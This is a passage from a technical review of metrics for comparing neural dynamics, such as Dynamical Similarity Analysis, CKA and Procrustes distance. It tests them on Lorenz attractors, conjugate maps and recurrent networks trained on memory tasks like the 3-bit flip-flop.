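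These numbers measure consistency rather than correctness, because each method was compared with its own scores for the original maps. The error also ignores changes of scale and constant shifts. A metric whose scores all rose by the same amount after a relabelling would therefore get a perfect result, even though conjugate pairs would no longer score 0.

The second set of experiments checked directly for scores of 0, using delayed copies of the activity as DSA normally does. The original system moves each state towards 1/2,

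$$f_r(y) = \tfrac12 + r\,(y - \tfrac12), \qquad r = 0.5 \text{ or } 0.8,$$

and its twins use the relabelling

$$h_{a,n}(x) = x - \frac{a}{2\pi n}\sin\!\big(2\pi n(x-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the distortion and $n$ the number of ripples. Each system supplied 50 trajectories of 150 steps, with 100 delays and a rank of 20. CSA never exceeded about 0.08. DSA started at 0 with no distortion and rose to between 0.5 and 0.8, even after the researchers had divided it by the square root of the rank. At one fixed distortion, CSA stayed near 0.02 for ranks from 5 to 99, and the undivided DSA score hardly changed either, so a higher rank would not have rescued DSA.

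### How much of the criticism stands

CSA had two advantages over DSA in these experiments. Its family of candidates always contained the true relabelling, which left only one or two numbers to find. In the contraction test, it also used the systems' known equations to compute the delayed measurements at any state it needed. Godara and colleagues say they gave CSA the right family to isolate the mathematical question. Their results show that a suitable alignment exists and that DSA misses it, but not that CSA could find one in brain recordings. If the family lacked the true relabelling, CSA could also produce false negatives. For larger problems, Godara and colleagues suggest flexible invertible neural networks, which is close to what DFORM already does with known equations.

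The contraction test also used a modified version of DSA. Godara and colleagues projected the delayed copies onto their leading directions but kept each direction's original scale, whereas Ostrow and colleagues whiten them. Whitening makes DSA insensitive to stretching in linear systems, so some of the reported distance may come from leaving it out. Running the same pairs with whitening would show whether it does.

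No pair in the contraction test should score high. The systems with $r = 0.5$ and $r = 0.8$ are topologically conjugate, because raising the distance from 1/2 to a suitable power and rescaling it turns one rate into the other, as the cube did above. The experiments also didn't include a non-conjugate pair designed to get a low DSA score. The evidence for false positives is mathematical, and nobody has yet shown how often they arise in fitted data.

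Ostrow and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism by allowing any invertible $C$ when only conjugacy matters, a version that Godara and colleagues did not test. It cannot help with the halving system and its partner on their raw states, since $C \times 0.125 \times C^{-1}$ is still 0.125. It also makes false positives more likely, because allowing more alignments can only lower the distance. Behrad and colleagues prefer fastDSA to kwDSA because fastDSA is sensitive to eigenvectors. This version would lose that sensitivity, because if two matrices have the same distinct eigenvalues, some invertible $C$ always turns one into the other.

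The ring and the contraction are both conjugate pairs, yet DSA scored the ring pair near 0 and the contraction pair far from 0. The number of units and how long the activity lasted could explain this. The ring network had at least 100 units and kept moving, so ten delays supplied more than 1,000 measurements of sustained activity. The contraction had one unit, and its state soon settled at 1/2, after which further time steps added almost no information. A benchmark could test these explanations separately by applying the same relabelling to systems with different numbers of units, and by comparing motion that persists with motion that dies away.

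## Testing the response to noise and mixed attractors

In a graded test, the researcher changes one factor of a system in known steps. The metric's score should change with that factor if it matters and stay level otherwise. Guilhot and colleagues built such a test from the Lorenz system, with noise as the factor that shouldn't affect the score and a second attractor as the factor that should.

### The Lorenz system

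The Lorenz system has three variables, which change at the rates

$$\dot x = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \dot y = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - \beta z .$$

Guilhot and colleagues set σ to 10 and β to 2.667, the usual values. The remaining parameter, ρ, determines which attractors exist. At a fixed point all three rates of change are 0, so $y = x$, $z = x^2/\beta$ and $x(\rho - 1 - z) = 0$. The origin always satisfies these equations. If ρ is above 1, two more points also satisfy them, at $x = y = \pm\sqrt{\beta(\rho-1)}$ and $z = \rho - 1$. These two points lose stability when ρ reaches about 24.74.

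| Regime | Range of ρ | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| One stable fixed point | Below 1 | Settles at the origin |
| Two stable fixed points | 1 to about 24.74 | Usually settles at one of the two outer points |
| Two unstable fixed points | Above about 24.74 | Circles one outer point, then the other, without repeating itself (at the usual value of 28) |

Guilhot and colleagues used all three regimes but did not list their values of ρ, so another researcher could reproduce the types of attractor but not the exact systems.

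### Sorting attractors by type

They first checked whether the metrics could distinguish the regimes. They took nine examples, presumably three per regime, each with 200 trials of 200 time steps, and compared every pair. All three metrics gave lower scores to pairs from the same regime than to pairs from different regimes. The average gap was 0.26 for DSA, 0.11 for CKA and 0.13 for Procrustes distance. DSA also separated the two sets of scores most clearly, since their box plots did not overlap.

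The size of these gaps is somewhat uncertain. Nine examples form only 36 distinct pairs, but Guilhot and colleagues report 81 scores per metric, apparently the full 9 × 9 table, which counts each pair twice and includes each example's comparison with itself. With three examples per regime, nine of the 27 same-type scores would then be self-comparisons, which should be 0 under any reasonable metric. If the distinct same-type pairs averaged 0.15, the reported average would be 0.10, and the gap would look 0.05 larger than it is.

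"Same type" is also a looser label than conjugacy. Two chaotic Lorenz systems with different values of ρ need not be conjugate, so a metric could correctly separate them.

### Halving the noise

For the noise test, Guilhot and colleagues made two copies of one stretch of a Lorenz trajectory, added a different sample of Gaussian noise to each, rescaled both to unit size and compared them. They did this with noise standard deviations of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025.

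They used seven stretches, one from the regime with a single stable point and three from each of the others. With 200 pairs of noise samples for each stretch, the test had 1,400 comparisons. Their examples from the first regime all looked like a line, which follows from the equations. At ρ = 0.5, for instance, a state near the origin approaches it at rates of about 10.5, 2.7 and 0.48 along three directions. The first two components soon become negligible, and the state then approaches the origin along the third direction.

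Both copies had the same underlying trajectory, so an ideal metric would give the same score at every noise level. Between the lowest and highest noise levels, the score changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.045 for CKA and 0.039 for Procrustes distance.

The noise here is measurement noise, added after the simulation. Unlike the noise in the three decision networks, it carries no information about the dynamics, so a metric could handle one kind well and the other badly.

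### Fading out a second attractor

The mixture test compares a noisy copy of attractor A with a sum of A, a different attractor B, and noise. Guilhot and colleagues reduced the noise and the amplitude of B together over the three levels, so the two recordings became more alike. The seven attractors give 42 ordered pairs of A and B, and 200 noise samples for each pair give 8,400 comparisons.

Ideally, the dissimilarity would fall in a straight line. R², the share of the variation in the scores that a straight line explains, was 0.99 for DSA, 0.96 for CKA and 0.97 for Procrustes distance.

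| Test | Ideal result | DSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting: gap between different and same types | Large | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Noise: change in score | 0 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Noise: change as a share of the sorting gap | 0 | 7% | 41% | 30% |
| Mixture: R² of a straight line | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

### Comparing changes across metrics

The table's third row gives each metric's change as a percentage of its sorting gap, because the raw changes are in different units. A change of 0.04 means more for a metric whose scores barely differ between unlike systems than for one whose scores range widely. DSA's advantage is larger on this measure. Its raw change is less than half that of the other two metrics, but its percentage is less than a quarter of theirs. These percentages are rough because they combine two analyses, and the doubt about self-comparisons applies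 to them too. Guilhot and colleagues also chose DSA's settings on this attractor test, while CKA and Procrustes distance had no settings to tune.

Dividing by the gap does not correct for nonlinear rescaling of a score. For small noise, $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ is proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation, but some researchers report the arccosine of CKA, an angle proportional to the standard deviation. Suppose $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ is 0.002 at the highest noise level. At a quarter of that standard deviation, it is 0.000125, a change of about 0.002. The corresponding angles are 0.063 and 0.016, a change of 0.047. The same metric therefore appears about 25 times more sensitive to noise on the same data when it is reported as an angle.

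### R² with three levels

An R² of 0.99 sounds much better than one of 0.96 when most of the possible range is in use. With three levels it isn't. If the scores are $a$, $b$ and $c$, let $m$ be the distance of $b$ from the midpoint of $a$ and $c$, as a fraction of the total fall $a - c$. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{4}{3}m^2}.$$

Suppose a metric gives scores of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10. The score falls by 0.12 and then by 0.08, so the first fall is one and a half times as large as the second, yet R² is still 0.99. If the entire fall happens in a single step, $m = 0.5$ and R² is 0.75, which is the lowest R² possible for a score that falls overall and never rises.

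If Guilhot and colleagues fitted the line to the average score at each level, the middle score was off the midpoint by about 9 per cent of the total fall for DSA, 15 per cent for Procrustes distance and 18 per cent for CKA. R² also doesn't depend on how far the score fell. A metric whose score went from 0.500 to 0.499 to 0.498 would have an R² of 1, even though the score barely changed as attractor B disappeared.

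### Should the line be straight?

Guilhot and colleagues justify the straight line by saying that the influence of the noise and the second attractor decreases linearly. But they halve the noise at each level, which is not a linear decrease. Amounts of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 have an R² of 0.96 against the level number, so a metric that tracked this halving exactly would get 0.96, the same as CKA and less than DSA. They don't report the exact amplitudes of attractor B, so the correct curve for the mixture is unknown.

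The amplitudes matter because they can change which metric looks better. Suppose two systems have one unit each. The recording from the first is a signal $A$, and the recording from the second is $A + aB$, where $B$ is a signal of the same size as $A$ and uncorrelated with it. Then $1 - \mathrm{CKA} = a^2/(1+a^2)$. The table compares this with the Procrustes distance between the two recordings after each is scaled to unit size.

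| Amplitude of B | CKA dissimilarity | R² | Procrustes distance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.77, 0.46, 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.31, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.77, 0.58, 0.32 | 0.99 |

Procrustes distance gives the straighter line if B is halved, and CKA does if B shrinks in equal steps. These differences are as large as those Guilhot and colleagues found between their three metrics.

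As B's amplitude shrinks, the ideal score from a metric of conjugacy would stay constant and drop to 0 only when B disappears, rather than follow a straight line. The sum of two Lorenz trajectories comes from a system with six variables, three for each attractor. As long as B has any amplitude, enough delayed copies of a noiseless recording can in principle recover all six, so the system behind the recording is the same at full amplitude and at a tenth of it. A straight line is reasonable to expect if a researcher wants to know how much of the activity each attractor accounts for, but that is a different notion of sameness.

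Because the noise and attractor B shrink together in the mixture test, the test also cannot show whether a metric responded to the noise or to the attractor. CKA's score fell by 0.045 in the noise test, which had no second attractor, so noise may explain some of its fall in the mixture test.

### Distance from zero

Guilhot and colleagues would also like a metric to behave as a ratio scale, with equal intervals and a zero that means full similarity. DSA did worst on this. In the noise test, the two recordings were nearly identical, but DSA's score stayed further from 0 than those of CKA and Procrustes distance. The researchers suggest that DSA may need further normalisation.

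This offset makes the noise result harder to interpret. Suppose a metric has a constant error of 0.10 on identical systems, and noise adds 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 at the three levels. If the two combine like independent errors, as the square root of the sum of squares, the scores are 0.108, 0.102 and 0.100. They change by only 0.007, compared with 0.03 for noise alone. A flat line can therefore mean that a metric is insensitive to noise or that a larger error hides its response. DSA's wide gap in the sorting test shows that it responds to some differences, but doesn't rule out that a larger error hides its response to noise.

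The settings may contribute to the offset. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delayed copies spaced six steps apart, so one window covers 193 of the 200 time steps and each trajectory yields only eight windows. A linear rule fitted to so few successive windows could easily differ between two noisy copies of one trajectory. A search that stopped at a poor alignment would also leave the score above 0.

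Guilhot and colleagues conclude that DSA "might have a very slight advantage" in these tests, and that such small differences don't show how the metrics will behave in more complex settings. This may understate DSA's advantage on the noise test, given the shares of 7, 41 and 30 per cent, but even a slight advantage is hard to defend on the mixture test.

### Noise and graded tests for newer metrics

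In *KoopSTD*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a metric that first separates activity into fast and slow components with a short-time Fourier transform, then estimates the Koopman eigenvalues and discards those that are probably artefacts of the fit. They tested it by sorting Lorenz trajectories with different values of ρ, noisy two-dimensional attractors from models of decision-making, and RNNs trained on a memory task. They claim it is more robust than existing metrics.

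Their scoring avoids some of the problems above. For each recording, the silhouette coefficient uses the average dissimilarity $a$ to the other recordings of its own type and the average dissimilarity $b$ to the nearest other type:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, leaves out self-comparisons, and does not change if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. It also penalises a metric for staying far from 0. In the following examples, the gaps are real but the other numbers are invented. A metric with $a = 0.30$ and $b = 0.56$ has a gap of 0.26 but a coefficient of only 0.46, while one with $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.13$ has a gap of 0.11 and a coefficient of 0.85. The sorting test of Guilhot and colleagues is worth recomputing with this coefficient, because DSA's lead might shrink or disappear. But the coefficient only measures sorting, so it cannot show whether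 scores rise in step with ρ.

*A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* (2025) uses a graded test with a better-founded prediction. Its metric, SGOT, compares both the eigenvalues of two fitted Koopman operators and the subspaces that belong to them. The reference system is a sum of two oscillations, at 0.5 and 1 hertz, sampled 200 times a second. The researchers changed it in four ways:

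- They moved the frequency of the 1-hertz oscillation.
- They changed how fast that oscillation decays.
- They turned it gradually from a sine wave into a square wave by adding higher harmonics.
- They left the system alone and changed only the sampling rate.

SGOT grew linearly almost everywhere in the first three series. In the first two, this follows from the continuous-time eigenvalues of an oscillation with frequency $f$ and decay rate $\gamma$, which are $-\gamma \pm 2\pi i f$. Equal steps in frequency or decay move these eigenvalues by equal distances. It is less obvious that SGOT should grow linearly for the square wave, because each added harmonic brings new eigenvalues and is weaker than the last.

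The fourth series tests whether a metric ignores how the analyst recorded the data. DSA's dependence on the sampling interval would count against it, even if both recordings used the same rate. Suppose the second oscillation runs at 1 hertz in one system and 1.5 hertz in another. With noiseless data and a rank of 4, the plain DSA distance between them is 0.02 at 200 samples a second and 0.44 at 10 samples a second. A researcher who compares raw DSA scores across studies could mistake this effect of the sampling rate for a difference between the systems.

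None of the four series adds noise. *Data-Based Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) examines noise alone and measures how much a score varies when the system stays the same. The researchers simulated one noisy Lorenz trajectory as a reference and 25 more from the same starting state, with white noise in the equation for $x$. They did the same for the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simplified model of a nerve cell. They then compared the histogram of the reference with that of each repeat, using three metrics, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance. For each metric they computed the mean score and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

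The coefficient of variation has no units, so it can be compared across metrics. But a constant offset lowers it by raising the mean, so a metric that wrongly gave every repeat a score of about 0.5 would look very stable. The researchers also removed outliers before computing it, which makes the typical score clearer but hides occasional failures. Those failures matter to someone who has only one pair of recordings. Metrics based on histograms also ignore the order of states, which is the main weakness of CKA and Procrustes distance.

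Behrad and colleagues do not make clear at which noise level kwDSA, the eigenvalue method, began to fail in the line-to-ring test. They write that its performance declined after a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.3, but they refer to the second plot, which shows a ratio of 213. In their work on rank selection, they used noise that grows with the signal, which is more like many real recordings than the constant noise in Guilhot and colleagues' tests.

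### A better graded test

A stricter version of the Lorenz test would vary the noise and the second attractor in separate series. It would use about ten levels instead of three, including one level with no second attractor, where a metric of conjugacy should drop. More levels make curvature much easier to see. A quantity that halves at every level has an R² of 0.96 over three levels but only 0.64 over ten. The researcher should derive the expected curve from the chosen notion of sameness before running any metric, and report the largest departure from that curve, since R² measures only how well a straight line fits.

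Each noise level also needs a control, a pair of recordings whose correct score is 0. Two copies of one trajectory are an easy control because their states match at every moment. Two runs of the same Lorenz system from different starting states are a harder control. In the chaotic regime the runs soon separate, so CKA and Procrustes distance would probably score them as different, while a metric of dynamics should not.

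Some controls should pair a clean recording with a noisy one, because equal noise in both recordings can hide a bias in the estimated dynamics. Suppose a system multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step, and measurement noise has a quarter of the state's variance. Least squares then estimates the multiplier as 0.72. Two equally noisy recordings of this system both give 0.72 and appear identical, but the estimates from a noisy recording and a clean one differ by 0.18.

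To put the metrics on a common scale, the researcher can use the control as the floor and a pair of clearly different attractors as the ceiling:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For example, with a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.36, a score of 0.15 rescales to 0.19. The floor and ceiling should come from separate simulations, repeated often enough to show how much each varies. If they differ by less than the usual variation between repeats, the metric cannot distinguish the levels between them.

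## Networks trained on a task whose solution is known

Simulated attractors cannot show whether a metric also works on networks that learned their dynamics, so researchers train many networks on one task, work out from the networks' equations how they solve it, and judge the metric against that solution. The metric should assign a low dissimilarity to networks that share a solution, even if their activity looks different, and a high one to networks whose solutions differ. The standard example is the 3-bit flip-flop, a memory task that Sussillo and Barak analysed in 2013.

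### The 3-bit flip-flop

The network has three input channels and three outputs. Each input is 0 most of the time, with an occasional pulse of 1 or −1. Each output must hold the value of the latest pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two channels. Each output is 1 or −1, so the network must be able to remember any of $2^3 = 8$ combinations.

One unit is enough to store one bit. Take

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(2x_t + u_t).$$

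Without input, this unit has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The outer two are stable and store the bit. The middle one is unstable, so the state moves away from it on either side. If the unit is at −0.96 and receives an input of 3, its state goes to 0.80, then 0.92 and 0.95, and settles at 0.96, which flips the bit. An input of 1 moves the state only to −0.72, which is still below 0, so it returns to −0.96.

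Three such units side by side have $3^3 = 27$ fixed points, arranged as a cube. The eight corners are stable and store the eight combinations. The 12 midpoints of the edges have one unstable direction each, the six centres of the faces have two, and the centre of the cube has three.

Trained networks have many more units, but they usually arrive at a similar arrangement. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical solution with eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. Saddles with one, two or three unstable directions route the state to the right corner after a pulse.

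### Finding the fixed points

Fixed-point analysis uses the network's equations rather than a similarity score, so its result does not depend on the metric under test. For a network with the update rule $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t)$, the analysis has four steps.

1. Hold the input at a constant value $u^*$. For the flip-flop this is 0 on all three channels, because the network has to keep its memory between pulses.
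2. Take many starting states, usually from the network's own trajectories, and adjust each one to minimise $q(x) = \tfrac12\lVert F(x,u^*) - x\rVert^2$. This quantity is 0 at a fixed point. Researchers also keep slow points, where the state moves so little that it is effectively still for the length of a trial.
3. At each point $x^*$, compute the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that says how much each unit's next value changes with each unit's current value. Near the point, the network then follows the linear rule $x_{t+1} \approx x^* + J(x_t - x^*)$.
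4. Find the eigenvalues of $J$. A small displacement shrinks along directions whose eigenvalue is below 1 in size and grows along those where it is above 1. A complex pair of eigenvalues means that the state also rotates.

In the one-unit example, $J$ is the single number $2(1 - x^{*2})$. It is 2 at the middle point, so a displacement doubles at each step. It is 0.17 at the outer points, so a displacement shrinks to a sixth of its size at each step.

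To compare whole networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues also recorded how the fixed points connect. They started each network slightly away from a fixed point, let it run, and noted which fixed point it reached. From 100 runs per fixed point, they built a graph with the fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as link weights. They used the networks' outputs to put the nodes in a common order, then measured the dissimilarity between two networks as the Euclidean distance between their graphs' tables of link weights.

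### What varied across thousands of networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a plain RNN and three gated architectures, including the GRU. They varied the activation function (tanh, which levels off at ±1, or ReLU, which sets negative values to 0), the number of units and the strength of regularisation. They trained each of 96 combinations with 30 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task. The three tasks were the 3-bit flip-flop, producing a sine wave at an instructed frequency, and context-dependent integration, in which the network adds up one of two noisy inputs and ignores the other.

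They compared the geometry with CKA and with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA, a relative of PWCCA, first drops the directions with little activity and then takes a plain average of the correlations. On all three tasks, the SVCCA scores grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar results. On the integration task, SVCCA scores were even higher between some trained networks and untrained ones than between those trained networks and trained networks with the other activation function.

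The fixed points varied less, but by how much depended on the task. On the flip-flop, the graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. On the sine task, each network had one unstable fixed point per frequency, with the state circling around it, and the graphs again did not group by architecture or activation function. On the integration task, all architectures had approximate line attractors, but the graphs still grouped by activation function. The gated networks also spread the integration over many directions, whereas the plain RNN used one. The flip-flop is therefore the safest of the three tasks for a test that assumes a shared solution.

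Even there, part of the agreement comes from how the researchers selected the networks. Their method can compare only graphs with the same number of nodes, so they discarded every network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one. The discarded networks made up less than 10 per cent of the population, but they were the ones most likely to have a different solution.

### Does DSA ignore the architecture?

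Ostrow and colleagues used the flip-flop to test whether DSA gives low scores to networks that differ in geometry but not in dynamics. They trained 240 networks of 50 units with the same four architectures and two activation functions, two learning rates and several seeds. They kept only networks with a mean squared error below 0.05 and gave them all the same 64 input sequences. They ran DSA with the settings given earlier for this memory task, which were ten dimensions per network, 75 delays and a rank of 100. The first three dimensions already held 95.9 per cent of the variance on average.

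They computed Procrustes distance and DSA for every pair of networks, then trained a linear classifier to predict a network's architecture or activation function from its dissimilarities to the others. The classifier was highly accurate with Procrustes distance but close to chance with DSA. The DSA scores were also close to 0.

This is the correct result if all 240 networks share a solution. Ostrow and colleagues inferred that they do from the fixed-point topology that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had reported, and from the cube visible in their own networks' activity. If networks with an unusual number of fixed points were as common here as in the earlier study, there could be up to about 24 of them. The training criterion could also admit some faulty solutions. A wrong sign gives a squared error of 4, so a network could have the wrong sign in just over 1 per cent of its outputs and still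 meet the criterion.

The larger problem is that a metric too insensitive to distinguish the networks would also produce scores near 0 and a classifier at chance. The shared input adds to this concern because DSA does not account for inputs, and the common pulses may have made the fitted matrices more alike. Ostrow and colleagues showed that DSA can separate the three decision networks with matched average paths, but those were different systems, analyzed with different settings. To rule out insensitivity, the flip-flop test needs to include networks that solve the same task in another way, with its DSA settings unchanged.

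### Flip-flop networks without fixed-point attractors

Such networks now exist. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, first train an ordinary reference network, then train a second network on the same task with an added penalty:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task error} + \lambda\, S(R_2, R_1).$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the activities of the two networks, $S$ measures how well a linear map predicts the reference's activity from the new network's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both activities exclude the directions that drive the output, because two networks that solve the task must match along those directions. A third network can be penalised for similarity to both earlier ones.

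CKA could not be used as the penalty, because a network can lower its CKA score without changing its solution, by keeping a copy of the reference solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity. Suppose the reference is a single signal, and the new network has that signal in one unit and an uncorrelated signal three times as large in another. CKA is then $1/\sqrt{1+3^4} \approx 0.11$, a dissimilarity of 0.89, although the new network contains the reference signal exactly. Predicting the reference from the new network avoids this problem, because a linear map can pick out the copy and ignore the rest.

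On the 3-bit flip-flop, the penalised networks held the eight memory states without fixed-point attractors. On context-dependent integration, Qian and Pehlevan compared two penalised networks with 40 ordinary ones, trained from ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. All the ordinary networks had the usual line attractors. The penalised ones kept the running total in oscillating activity, and their fixed points were unstable. DSA placed them much further from the ordinary networks than the ordinary networks were from each other. It also partly grouped the ordinary networks by the scale of their initial weights, so it was sensitive to some differences among networks with the same type of solution.

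These results make it less likely that DSA's low scores on the flip-flop were due to insensitivity alone, but they come from a different task and from a large difference in dynamics. They also do not show that DSA is better than a geometric metric at finding different solutions, since the penalty forced the geometry to differ too. A flip-flop test would have to combine several kinds of pair, all scored with the same settings:

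| Pair | Expected dissimilarity | What a wrong score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of trials from one network | Close to 0 | Error from sampling, fitting or alignment |
| Ordinary networks with different architectures | Low | Sensitivity to geometry |
| An ordinary and a penalised network | High | Insensitivity to the solution |

A metric that responds only to geometry should fail on the second row, and a metric that always returns 0 fails on the third. The researcher would still have to find every network's fixed points, because a penalty on geometry does not guarantee a new solution.

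### How far do networks share a solution?

Researchers disagree about how much variety to expect among networks trained on one task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) argues that every task has a space of solutions, which fall into a handful of types. Some differences appeared only when the researchers tested the networks outside their training conditions. Qian and Pehlevan, by contrast, stress that ordinary training often leads to effectively one solution. They cite work in which a large population of RNNs trained on a context-dependent decision task occupied only one corner of the space of solutions compatible with brain data.

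In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured this variety, which they call solution degeneracy, in 3,400 plain RNNs. Their tasks were the flip-flop, sine waves, comparing two stimuli across a delay, and tracking a position from movement. They trained 50 networks per condition to nearly the same error. On the flip-flop the limit was 0.001, a fiftieth of the limit Ostrow and colleagues used. They measured how much the networks differed in dynamics (average DSA distance), in weights (after renumbering units for the best match), and in behaviour (the spread of errors on trials or delays longer than those in training).

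| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less | More | Less |
| Stronger feature learning | Less | More | More |
| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Low-rank or sparse weights | Less | Less | Less |

Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's internal activity rather than reusing what its random starting weights provide. The researchers made the task harder mainly by adding channels, so their evidence suggests that networks trained on a 3-bit flip-flop should have more similar dynamics than networks trained on a 1-bit one. To get a set of networks with a shared solution, one could therefore use several channels, large networks and regularisation. The networks' weights need not be similar, because harder tasks made the weights more varied while the dynamics became more alike.

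Huang and colleagues also built the control in the first row of the earlier table by splitting each network's trajectories into two sets and computing the DSA distance between them. For the flip-flop, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for this noise floor lay between 0.006 and 0.016. Across the tasks, distances between different networks were on average about ten times the noise floor, so they conclude that the networks really differ.

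This can be consistent with the finding that flip-flop networks share their fixed points. Suppose one network stores a bit with the rule $\tanh(2x)$ and another with $\tanh(3x)$. The two are topologically conjugate, and each has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. But in one step, a small displacement from a stable point shrinks to 17 per cent of its size in the first network and to 3 per cent in the second. DSA is sensitive to such rates, so it can give the pair a score above 0. Shared fixed points are therefore grounds for predicting that two ordinary networks score lower than an ordinary network paired with a penalised one, but not that they score exactly 0.

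The study is not independent evidence for DSA, because it used DSA to measure the variety in dynamics. Huang and colleagues justified this choice partly by the results of Guilhot and colleagues. When they used SVCCA instead, the four changes no longer had uniform effects. They expected this, since SVCCA ignores the order of states, but a sceptic could equally conclude that the amount of variety depends on the metric. Counting fixed points in the same networks would help decide between these explanations. Huang and colleagues also treated networks as equivalent if they reached similar training error, and left tasks with several distinct solutions to future work.

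*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes differences that a single score can hide. Networks trained with the same task and error measure developed different ways of switching between rhythms. Across training runs, the group of units behind the slow theta rhythm stayed largely separate, while the groups for three other rhythms overlapped in varying ways. The study also cites a working-memory task on which some networks stored the item in the timing of an oscillation and others in the level of activity. One network of each kind would make a natural test pair with different solutions, without a penalty.

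*Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) removed individual couplings between directions of activity in 64-unit networks trained on the flip-flop, sine waves and context-dependent integration. The couplings that could be removed without harm varied between tasks and between trained networks, though there were only three networks per task. Networks with different couplings can still have the same fixed points, but the solutions of these networks differ if a researcher defines a solution by what the network's connections do.

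### Judging models fitted to neural activity

Networks with known solutions can also test methods that try to recover dynamics from recordings. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues built a collection of such tests, which they called *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) and renamed *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* in the published version (2026). They train a network on a task, turn its activity into artificial spikes, and fit a second model to the spikes. Because they know the first network's equations, they can check whether the second model found the right dynamics. The published version has five tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, a set of 15 cognitive tasks, control of a simulated arm, a memory stored in the timing of an oscillation, and a comparison of two cues by a nearly chaotic network.

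| Metric | What it measures | Needs the true system? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate R² | Match between the model's firing rates and the true ones | Yes |
| State R² | How much of the model's internal activity the true states explain | Yes |
| Input R² | How well the inferred inputs account for the true ones | Yes |
| Co-smoothing bits per spike | Prediction of spikes from neurons withheld from the model | No |
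| Cycle-consistency | How much of the internal activity can be recovered from the model's own firing rates | No |
| DSA | Difference between the fitted dynamics | Yes |
| Wasserstein distance | Mismatch between the distributions of predicted and observed activity | No |
| Lyapunov spectrum | How fast nearby trajectories separate or converge | Only for comparison with the true value |

State R² measures how well the true activity predicts the model's activity, so it falls when the model has activity that the true network lacks. Versteeg and colleagues fitted 35 models with 2 to 64 internal dimensions to the flip-flop data. The smallest could not reproduce the firing rates, and the largest had activity that the true network lacked. On the oscillation task, increasing model size raised Rate R² from 0.68 to 0.77 but lowered State R² from 0.97 to 0.92. Choosing the model with the best fit would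 therefore have meant choosing one with less accurate internal activity. The models also appeared to store the memory in the level of activity, although the true network stored it in the timing.

The flip-flop data produced an even clearer failure when the models also had to infer the inputs. Some models recovered internal activity almost identical to the true network's, but only those that inferred the inputs accurately also had fixed points that formed the expected cube. The others lacked the relevant fixed points because their inferred inputs produced activity that should have come from the dynamics. This is the same problem as in the halving and adding systems, but in trained models. A metric that uses only the activity is unlikely to distinguish the two kinds of model, so they would be a demanding test for metrics that also use inputs or equations.

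*A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (Duran Urriago, 2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, added the Poisson-clicks task to the benchmark. In this task, a network judges which of two sides produced more clicks. The thesis also extended the comparison to fixed points and their timescales, and found that models can fit the data without preserving the timescales of the network that produced it. Rate R² and DSA were robust across models, while State R² and cycle-consistency were reliable only for models with few dimensions.

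This could happen when trials are short. A displacement that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each step has a time constant of $-1/\ln\lambda$ steps, which is about 1,000 steps for $\lambda = 0.999$ and 100 for $\lambda = 0.99$. After ten steps, 99 per cent of the displacement is left for $\lambda = 0.999$ and 90 per cent for $\lambda = 0.99$, and noisy spikes can easily hide this difference. A model could therefore fit short trials well even if its displacements decay ten times too fast. A test can catch this by comparing the eigenvalues at matching fixed points, or by running both systems for much longer than the trials used for fitting.

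## Networks trained on parts of a compound task

A similarity metric can be tested against an ordinal prediction based on networks' training history instead of a known solution. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Uniquely Captures How Computations Develop in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) builds such a test from a compound task, which combines several simpler ones. The prediction depends on an earlier finding that recurrent networks reuse pieces of their dynamics across tasks. The paper also has a version under another title.

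### How networks reuse their dynamics

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on up to 15 tasks. Leaving out noise, most of the networks followed the rule

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,h_t + \gamma\,\sigma(W_{\text{rec}}h_t + W_{\text{in}}u_t + b), \qquad \gamma = 0.2,$$

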